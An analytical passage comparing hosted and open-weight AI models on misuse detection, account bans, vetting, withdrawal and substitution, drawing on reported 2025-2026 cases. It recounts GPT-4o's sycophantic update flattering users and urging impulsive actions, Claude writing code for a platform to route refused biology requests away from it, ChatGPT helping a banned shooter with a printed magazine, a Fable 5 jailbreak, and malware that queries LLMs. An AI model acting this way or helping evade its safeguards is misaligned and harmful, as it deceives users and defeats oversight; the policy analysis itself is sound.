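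Anthropic and OpenAI looked for misuse of their hosted models and published some of what they found. A developer whose model runs on other people's computers has no comparable records, however responsible it is. Defenders of open-weight release therefore can't use the length of the two companies' reports as evidence that people misuse hosted models more. Companies that serve open-weight models from their own servers could investigate their customers in the same way, and would presumably find misuse too.

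Critics of open-weight release can make the opposite mistake by treating a lack of reports as a sign of extensive hidden misuse. Reports may be scarce because misuse goes unseen or because it is rare. A lack of reports is more informative for some harms than for others. People would notice a large epidemic or a major power cut whatever model was involved, so the absence of such events is weak evidence about both open-weight and hosted models. Fraudulent messages, by contrast, may never be reported, and even when victims do report one, the police may be unable to tell which model wrote it.

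A few cases of private use have come to light. In September 2026 Google reported that a Chinese spying group had been breaking into organisations' cloud systems and installing open-source models there. According to Ynet's *גוגל* ("Google"), an Israeli account of the report, this gave the group free computing power and let it avoid the monitoring on commercial APIs. Anthropic came across private models in Mali's surveillance platform and in the work of a Chinese military researcher, who was running one on an internal network alongside Claude.

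In these cases the users of private models also accessed something that other people were monitoring, such as a victim's cloud account or Claude itself. Someone who ran an open-weight model only on their own computer would not have appeared in either company's report unless the resulting attack exposed them. The cases confirm that dangerous actors use private models, but they can't show how often.

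### The cost in privacy

To monitor users, a provider has to process what they write, and sometimes its staff have to read it. The burden falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users intends harm, and that a classifier flags all 12,000 of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 1.2 million innocent people, or 100 for every misuser. Reviewing the innocent accounts for five minutes each would take about 100,000 hours. A large company could hire enough reviewers to do that, but they would have read the private conversations of more than a million innocent people.

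Those conversations can contain sensitive information. The customers whose requests Moonshot forwarded thought they were using its own model, Kimi. One of them, an engineer at a major Chinese state-owned company, had entered internal code and working login details from several businesses. Another, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about one person's movements. Moonshot exposed this information by forwarding the requests, but Anthropic also examined them during its investigation and published a description. The person under surveillance presumably had no say in how the data was collected or shared.

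Anthropic sees a public benefit in some of this knowledge. It points out that researchers accidentally reveal secrets that could give governments early warning of a biological threat, and that providers can now see things that even governments cannot. Such a warning is an advantage of hosted models if it is correct and reaches somebody who can act on it. But a company that can spot a weapons programme in its users' conversations can also learn about a journalist's sources or a competitor's plans, and a government could demand the same information for worse reasons.

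Keeping less data would reduce these dangers but make misuse harder to investigate. A provider could compromise by storing only flagged exchanges, deleting records after a short period, or requiring retention only for sensitive subjects such as advanced biology. Each choice leaves gaps, since a project made up of harmless-looking requests may not trigger a flag until the provider has discarded the earlier ones. Customers who find even limited retention unacceptable can run an open-weight model themselves, but outsiders cannot distinguish their private use from that of someone hiding a crime.

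## Do account bans keep misusers out?

When a provider bans someone, it closes their account, which usually cuts off stored conversations and any paid subscription. It can also block the email address, phone number or payment card behind the account. But the person can try to sign up again, and they keep everything the model has already supplied, which is why Mali's surveillance platform kept running after Anthropic's ban. A ban is therefore most effective when the misuser still needs a lot of help from the model and can't easily get back in.

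### The price of a new identity

Suppose a fraudster makes $50 a day with a hosted model's help, and the provider bans each account after ten days. Each account then brings in $500. If signing up again takes a free email address and ten minutes, a ban barely reduces the fraudster's income.

Now suppose the provider asks every user for an identity document and a matching photograph, and that a stranger's verified account costs $300 on the black market. The fraudster still makes $200 per account. At $600 an account, the fraud stops paying. Faster detection has a similar effect: if the provider bans each account after five days, it brings in only $250, and even the $300 identity is a bad buy. In general, it pays to return as long as

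*daily gain × days before the ban > cost of a new identity*

These prices are invented, and the rule only fits people motivated by profit. Someone with a 100-day weapons project would need ten accounts, which would cost $3,000 at the lower verified price. That is a tenth of the largest budget Clymer and colleagues gave their hypothetical novices, and negligible for a state. Buying verified identities also carries another risk, because each one belongs to a real person who might notice or tell someone.

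Checks at sign-up also miss accounts that people open in advance. According to Anthropic, a Russia-based freelance team that used Claude to write software for attack drones had created its accounts by early 2026 but didn't start the drone project until mid-May. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work. If a provider bans only the offending account in such a case, the team can still use the other eight, but banning all nine also cuts off harmless work.

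However, a new email address doesn't always hide a link to banned accounts. The reseller behind the orthopoxvirus application had opened its account shortly before use with a randomly generated address. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to proxies, or relay servers, also used by an account farm the company had already banned. Earlier bans can make later ones quicker if the provider keeps a record of such links.

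### A virology platform that came back

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that would affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. The mosquito-borne virus causes fever and severe pain that can last for months, and no licensed drug treats it. Such research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

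The investigation led to an intermediary platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Many were virologists with civilian or military affiliations. The platform hid its users' locations by routing their traffic through the United States. Its developers had built it with Claude's help, using grey-market resellers and accounts in made-up names. They knew Claude's refusals bothered their customers, so they added a fallback that passed refused requests to a competitor's model.

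Anthropic banned all the associated accounts when it finished the investigation in May. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and the other affected AI companies what it had found. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform again using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers kept using Claude through business partners that stored no data.

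The operator then changed the service to send sensitive biology prompts to more permissive models from the start. Before launch, the operator ran a test that failed if any such prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator described the job as fixing excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also progressed, and Claude helped edit the resulting documents, which emphasised functions that the virus had lost rather than gained. Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal, and says it is still banning accounts as it finds them.

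The bans seem to have delayed the operator by a few days. The classifier had a larger effect because it stopped Claude from helping the applicants with the original request and gave the operator a reason to keep such requests away from Claude. Anthropic also learned a good deal when the operator returned, but through monitoring rather than the ban.

Anthropic is the only source for this account, and outsiders can't check it. The company withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure what the researchers were trying to do, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Given that uncertainty, it would be wrong to call the case a foiled weapons plot.

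### Accounts by the thousand

Companies copying a model need far more accounts than a scientist writing a grant application. In a letter of 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba and its Qwen lab of illicit distillation. Reuters (2026), which saw the letter, reports that the campaign produced more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might produce. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

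In September, Anthropic reported a much higher figure of over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The operators had two main pools of accounts. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through people's homes to hide who was behind them. When Anthropic banned this pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second, so even thousands of bans at once interrupted the campaign only briefly.

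Public accusations don't seem to have worked any better. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Anthropic competes with these companies, and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that it took its complaint about Alibaba to senators and White House officials. Independent confirmation would therefore be useful.

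Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each one separately. When it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can also demand proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it. This should hinder distillation more than most kinds of misuse, because distillation takes many accounts, while someone who wants help with one toxin needs only one. If each verified identity cost $300 (an invented figure), 25,000 of them would cost $7.5 million.

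### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She shot her mother and brother at home and six people at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its misuse-detection systems flagged it, but had not referred her to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

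According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it decided that the account did not meet that standard. It also said it was wary of over-enforcement, since an unexpected police visit can be distressing. Some of its employees had disagreed. Victims' relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have since brought 41 lawsuits. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) ("OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits") reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

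She kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account. According to CP24 (2026), OpenAI told the Canadian government that it discovered this account only after the police named her, and that she had evaded its systems for stopping banned users from opening new ones. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* also says that she created it after the ban. But the usage figures in OpenAI's court filing of November 2026, as Infobae reports them, start in January 2025, so she may already have had the account in June. If so, checks on new sign-ups would not have caught it, and OpenAI would have had to search its existing accounts for others belonging to her.

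Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports from the shooter's chat history that ChatGPT answered her question about testing a gun magazine in September 2025, three months after the ban. A week later it praised a photograph of a 35-round magazine she had 3D-printed, and when the magazine developed a fault some weeks later, the chatbot offered to help her fix it. Between June 2025 and the attack she also used ChatGPT to discuss explosives, suicide and fantasies about mass shootings. OpenAI points out in its filing that she sent only about three messages a day from November, compared with about 30 before, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

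In a letter of 26 February, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban, strengthen its rules on contacting the police, and set up a direct line to Canadian law enforcement, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Global News adds that OpenAI had already revised its criteria for warning the authorities "several months ago". The company says that under the new rules it would have reported the account it banned in June. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols, the country's AI minister said in Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

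OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). It has also asked the court in California to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that, unlike psychotherapists, it had no duty to warn the police.

Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, which was still eight months away. The police might have intervened, or might have found nothing they could act on. OpenAI had a warning because it hosted the model, but closing one account made very little use of it. If she had been running an open-weight model on her own computer, no company could have decided whether to report her.

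### More bans, less prevention

Providers can easily count the accounts they close, but the totals are hard to interpret. The first pool of accounts in the Alibaba campaign was about six times as large as the group of 832 that Anthropic studied after banning them over a year for malicious cyber activity. A combined total would mostly consist of accounts that one organisation opened in bulk.

When bans fail, the number of bans can even rise, because people who return can be banned again. In the invented example, 1,000 would-be misusers get harmful help from the hosted model, the provider stops half of them in time, and the banned people stay away. Suppose instead that some of them open new accounts and get help again, the provider again catches half, and this continues until each person has either succeeded or given up.

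| Share of banned misusers who return each time | Accounts banned | Misusers kept out for good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| 10% | 526 | 474 |
| 80% | 833 | 167 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 |

If banned users need only a free email address to get back in, 80 per cent might return. If the provider verifies identity, 10 per cent might. The provider with the weaker check would then report over 300 more bans but keep out only about a third as many misusers. If every banned user returned, all 1,000 misusers would eventually succeed, as they would with the open-weight model, and the bans would only have delayed them.

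Appeal counts are evidence of how often a provider bans the wrong people, not of whether bans keep misusers out. Innocent users who can open a new account in ten minutes may not bother to appeal, so a low number of successful appeals doesn't prove that wrongful bans are rare. If the provider verified identity, these users would have more reason to appeal, because a mistaken ban would be much harder to get round.

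A more useful figure would be the share of banned misusers who are back within, say, three months. The provider can't just count them, because it will miss those it doesn't recognise, as OpenAI missed Van Rootselaar's second account. It could instead estimate the share by paying testers to get banned and then try to return, using the same resellers and proxies as real misusers.

### Vetting users before they get access

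A provider can reserve its riskiest capabilities for people it has checked, instead of letting everyone in and banning the misusers it finds. Anthropic concluded from its venom and toxin cases that checking users first is the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably detect what an expert intends to do with the answer. Applicants would have to accept the identity checks and data retention that Anthropic considers necessary.

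Project Glasswing and the registration schemes OpenAI and Anthropic run for cybersecurity work already follow this approach. A banned user can't regain this access just by using a new email address, because they have to pass the checks again.

There is some evidence that restricting access discourages people who would otherwise exploit a model. Anthropic says that seven Chinese labs have attacked its generally available models since February, but that it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. It might have missed some attempts, and distillation requires heavy traffic, which would stand out among a few approved customers. A single person misusing an approved account would be much less conspicuous.

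Vetting could reduce the risk greatly where a few skilled people account for most of the danger. In the earlier example with 100 skilled would-be misusers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk was 9.5 per cent if all of them got help. If vetting admitted only five of them, the risk would fall to 0.5 per cent. Even if the unrestricted model doubled each person's chance, the risk would be only about 1 per cent.

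But vetting may be worst at excluding people like the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases, who might well have passed a check of their employer and qualifications had they been in a permitted country. An approved user can also start misusing the model later or have their API key stolen, so the provider has to keep monitoring users after approving them.

Like volunteer software maintainers, other people with good reasons to apply may be shut out. A hospital that can't let an outside company store its data may fail a retention requirement, and a vaccine researcher in an unsupported country can't apply at all. For them, an open-weight model may be the only capable one available.

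### Bans on paper

Open-weight developers can also prohibit harmful uses in their licences. They might sue a company they catch violating the prohibition, but it mostly restrains people who want to follow the rules.

Some bans on hosted models are hardly any stronger. If a provider closes an account and then makes no effort to recognise its owner, the owner can come back under a new account. People use proxies, resellers and stolen API keys to get round Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries so often that it can't be keeping determined groups out, though it did give the company grounds to close the venom and toxin accounts.

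Account bans give hosted models a real advantage over open weights when the misuser needs the model for weeks or months and has few identities for opening new accounts. This could be true of a small-time fraudster or a lone novice attempting a weapons project, provided that the provider asks for more than an email address and looks for linked accounts. It isn't true of an organised group with money and a stock of accounts. Restricting access to vetted users has a better chance of stopping such a group, but only for the capabilities that the provider withholds from everyone else.

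## What does the power to withdraw or change a model achieve?

A provider that hosts a model can do more than ban people one at a time. It can change the model for all its users, or stop offering it. These powers differ in how many people they affect and in what they leave behind:

| Action | Harm it can prevent | Harm it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off one user | That person's further use, unless they return under another account | What they have already done, and the answers, code and tools they have saved |
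| Patching a safeguard | Further misuse through the flaw that the patch closes | Misuse before the patch |
| Rolling back a version | Further harm from faults that the new version introduced | Decisions people made on the faulty version's advice |
| Ending all access | All further use through the provider | Earlier misuse, and any copies of the weights held elsewhere |

All four can shorten the period in which harm builds up. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak, 100 people a day use it successfully, and each misuse costs its victims $10,000. Over a year that comes to 36,500 misuses and $365 million. If the provider patches the flaw after ten days, the totals are 1,000 misuses and $10 million. If each misuse also has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the patch lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 31 per cent to 1 per cent.

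A quick response can therefore reduce tail risk as well as everyday harm, but only if something alerts the provider before the catastrophe. With fraud, complaints from the first victims can help the provider protect later ones. But if one person finds a jailbreak, tells nobody and uses it to start an epidemic, the epidemic may be the first sign of the problem. A patch could then prevent another epidemic, but not the one already under way.

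### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and completed the rollout the next day. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

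OpenAI could have caught the problem before launch. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Its other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and this quickly removed much of the effect. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new faults. Users had the sycophantic version, in some form, for up to five days.

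The rollback protected people who would have used the faulty version the following week, but it did nothing for anyone who had already made a bad decision on its advice. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people had done so.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have recalled in the same way. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. The contrast is fair, but it omits an advantage of open weights. Someone who runs their own copy decides when to replace it, so a bad update can't reach them overnight.

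### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

The cause was a US government order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*,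 describe the order as a private letter imposing an export control that required Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use either model.

The order did not bar Americans, but they lost access too because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A provider that already knew its users' nationalities could have applied the order more narrowly.

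A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and did not justify recalling a product. It checked the report and found that several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

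If those tests were sound, the suspension prevented very little misuse through this technique, since the other models stayed available. It might still have prevented misuse through a more serious jailbreak that nobody had reported. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was reasonable, because Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger and, according to the company, the government's letter contained no details of its concern.

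While access was suspended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests still go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

A patch like this is much less disruptive than a suspension and is probably enough when a jailbreak unlocks only one kind of help. Anthropic treats universal jailbreaks as far more serious. If somebody published one for a model as capable as Fable 5, a provider might have good reason to suspend access until it had a fix.

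On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American companies and federal agencies. Bove (2026) puts their number at more than 100 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve its few users individually.

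### Copies that outlast a withdrawal

An open-weight developer can take down its own download page, and sites such as Hugging Face can delist copies that other people have uploaded. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, though existing copies remain usable.

Meta could not withdraw its LLaMA language models after their weights leaked in 2023. It had announced the models that February and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people pass files directly between their own computers, so no single website held the only copy. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

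Delisting a model has some effect on casual misusers, who may not bother to search beyond the usual sites, but almost none on people who saved a copy or know where to find one. A developer can also publish a safer replacement, which many ordinary users will adopt, but misusers have a strong incentive to keep the old version.

The copies are also hard to find. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying internet-accessible computers that ran open models through a program called Ollama. They found thousands of such deployments, hundreds of them with the guardrails deliberately removed, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. About 30 per cent of the computers were in China and 20 per cent in the United States, so no single government could order them all to stop.

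Those numbers measure the opportunity for misuse better than they measure harm. The researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harmful activity. They could not observe computers that were not exposed to the internet, which a careful misuser would presumably prefer.

One partial remedy is to delay releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a developer first offers limited access, then releases the weights if nothing alarming turns up. During the first stage, the developer has all the powers of a hosted provider. Z.AI did a short version of this when it waited two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. A developer can use this stage to catch a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which users noticed within days, but won't learn of a dangerous use that somebody invents a year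 later.

### Malware that needs a working key

Some malicious software queries an AI model while running and uses the answers to decide what to do or to write new code. If the model is hosted, the software has to carry an API key, a password that identifies a customer's account. The provider can cancel that key, which cuts off model access for every copy of the software that uses it, including copies already on victims' computers.

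Researchers at SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research arm, used these keys to hunt for such software. They searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 containing over 6,000 different keys (Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, *LABScon25 Replay*). Most came from legitimate programmers who had carelessly left keys in their files, and were not malware (Paganini, 2025, *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*).

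The search did turn up MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. In late 2023, OpenAI shut down the API address that MalTerminal relied on, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*, so the program would not have worked after that without changes.

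Two other programs described by Paganini show that the power to cut off a model depends on where it runs. PromptLock, a prototype of AI-driven ransomware, ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on a local machine, so there was no API key to cancel. LameHug used an open-weight model from Alibaba but reached it through Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face could cut off that access but could not stop the attackers from running the same weights themselves.

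Attackers can also use several providers so that they depend less on any one key. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. It sends a fixed list of actions to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) and carries out whichever action most of them select. If one provider cancelled the program's key, the program could presumably continue with the other three. Researchers at Cisco Talos confirmed the design by examining the code, but their copy contained only dummy keys and they never saw it attack anyone.

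For now, the power to cancel keys is useful against a small and mostly experimental class of malware. It works best if providers share what they find, since a program that can use any of four models keeps running until it loses access to all of them.

### Krikorian's argument about customers

Krikorian, of Mozilla, thinks critics of open weights make too much of revocation. His reply to Amodei has three steps:

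1. The power to revoke access comes from the API contract and is not a feature of the model.
2. A contract applies only to a laboratory's own customers.
3. The people Amodei fears were never customers, so revocation does not affect them.

He adds that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, which publish some of the most capable open-weight models, are mostly beyond the US government's reach. Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of them small enough to run on a laptop, so there is "no single kill switch to throw".

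The first step is only partly right. A contract gives a provider the legal right to close an account, but the provider can do so in practice because the model runs on its servers. It can therefore also cut off people who never signed a contract. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool whose buyers paste in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. The buyers have no contract with the providers under those keys, but each provider can disable a stolen key as soon as somebody reports it.

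The third step is false as a general claim. The consultant in Mali, the rocket builders in Yemen and the Chinese spies who used Claude Code all used Anthropic's own service, and Anthropic cut them off. It acted late, and some of them kept what they had built, but they could no longer count on Claude for the next stage.

Krikorian is right about people who use only open weights, since they have no account to close. Help Net Security reports that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply on 16 underground forums that the security company Bitsight followed from February to August 2026. Some members removed the models' safety training themselves. Forum posts are better evidence of interest than of use, so we can't tell from them how many criminals have switched to open-weight models.

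Even where Krikorian is right, his point supports the parity reply less than it may seem to. Amodei objected that open weights can't be switched off, and Krikorian agrees. His argument works better against a policy of forcing American companies to keep their weights private than against a comparison of the risks of open and hosted models. Such a policy would not let anyone recall the foreign models that people have already downloaded.

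### What governments can order

Governments can also make use of a provider's power to withdraw a hosted model. They can find the provider, and it has staff, assets and revenue to lose, which is why a letter was enough to take Fable 5 offline the same day. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, it raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models at all.

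The European Union has a more explicit power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can evaluate a model and request that the provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

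These powers cover open-weight models too, but they would achieve less. A hosted provider can obey by refusing service to European users or by shutting the model down. An open-weight developer can't carry out an effective recall because it doesn't know who has copies.

A government can also misuse this power, for example by ordering a withdrawal on thin evidence or to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". This would protect providers and users from arbitrary orders, but it would also take longer, which could matter if attackers were already using a universal jailbreak.

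### Theft of the weights

A provider can withdraw a hosted model only while it controls the weights. If an employee, a hacker or a foreign intelligence service copies them, the thief can use the model as freely as anyone can use an open-weight one. In January 2024, an employee of an early-access customer of the French company Mistral leaked the weights of a model that Mistral had not published. A competitor can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities into its own system, which will keep working if the original provider shuts down.

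How much theft weakens the case for hosting depends on how likely it is and on what the thief does with the weights. In the earlier invented example, a hosted model withdrawn after two years led to 1,000 successful misuses, and an open-weight model used for five years led to 5,000. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody steals and publishes the hosted model's weights, leading to another 5,000 successful misuses. The expected total for the hosted model then rises by 500, to 1,500. The two models' totals would be equal if the chance of theft were 80 per cent.

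A state that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so ordinary fraud would hardly change. But a well-resourced group would have the model without any safeguards, and the theft could therefore add much more to tail risk than to everyday harm.

### Reasons a provider may wait

Companies can be slow to act even when they have full control. In January 2026 xAI took eleven days to first restrict Grok's image editing, although the edited pictures were appearing in public. OpenAI ignored a warning from its own testers about GPT-4o. A provider trying to discover a hidden plot would have much less evidence than either company had.

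Part of the difficulty is that companies have no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what attackers can already do with other tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
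- How easily can other people find it?

Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. But its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, and by then even a very fast response could only limit the damage.

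A provider may also have a financial reason to delay withdrawing a model. When the Fable dispute began, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted government requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei may have been right on the evidence, but investors would also have disliked a voluntary recall. Once the models were offline, the planned share sale gave Anthropic a reason to settle with the government. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* reports that the shutdown was costly and that critics thought it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up.

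Withdrawing a model also harms the people who depend on it. When Fable 5 went offline, existing sessions ended in an error and other companies' software could no longer reach it, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* ("The US orders Anthropic to keep foreigners away from the best AI models"). New sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to Opus 4.8 or another model the user had chosen, which reduced the disruption. The approved defenders who used Mythos 5 to look for software flaws lost access for two weeks, and some of those outside the United States lost it for longer.

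Customers can prepare for withdrawal by keeping an open model ready to take over, as Krikorian advises developers who rely on a hosted one. Providers can help by keeping an older, safer version available, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. Without these preparations, withdrawing a model becomes harder to justify as it gains users, even though small harms add up fastest through widely used models.

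## Do hosted controls matter if open substitutes exist?

A misuser can keep an open-weight model as a backup, just as a careful customer can. A provider that refuses a request, bans an account or withdraws a model prevents harm only if the blocked person gives up, loses time or settles for weaker help. These measures barely hinder someone who can switch to an equally good model.

This movement, displacement, can also lead to another hosted model, as it did when the virology platform rerouted refused requests to a competitor.

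### What a blocked misuser finds

In the invented example, the hosted model stops 9,500 of 10,000 would-be misusers, and 30 per cent of those it stops, or 2,850 people, try an open-weight model instead. Suppose half of them succeed if the open-weight model is some months behind the hosted one, and all of them succeed if it is equally good.

| Best open-weight model available | Misuses that hosted controls prevent | Misuses added by publishing a model as good as the hosted one |
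|---|---|---|
| None that can help | 9,500 | 2,850 |
| Some months behind | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| Equal to the hosted model | 6,650 | 0 |

The table counts only people whom the hosted model turned away. As open-weight models catch up, the harm from another open release falls much faster than the value of hosted controls. A developer can therefore justify releasing the second open-weight model to match the hosted model much more easily than the first.

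Hosted controls still matter for some harms because the people involved would not switch to an open model. A person in distress who talks to ChatGPT is not trying to get around its safeguards, so they are just as useful to that person when an equally good open-weight model exists. Many of the people who asked Grok for sexualised pictures would probably not have installed an image generator at home. The people who would switch are mainly those determined enough to look for an alternative, and they matter most for tail risk.

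An older model might give no useful help to a project that needs the best one available. Hosted controls would then delay the project until open-weight models caught up, so the value of those controls would depend on how long that took.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual models can be further behind. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 scored by Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier.

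In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed models in hacking ability alone. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had previously found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

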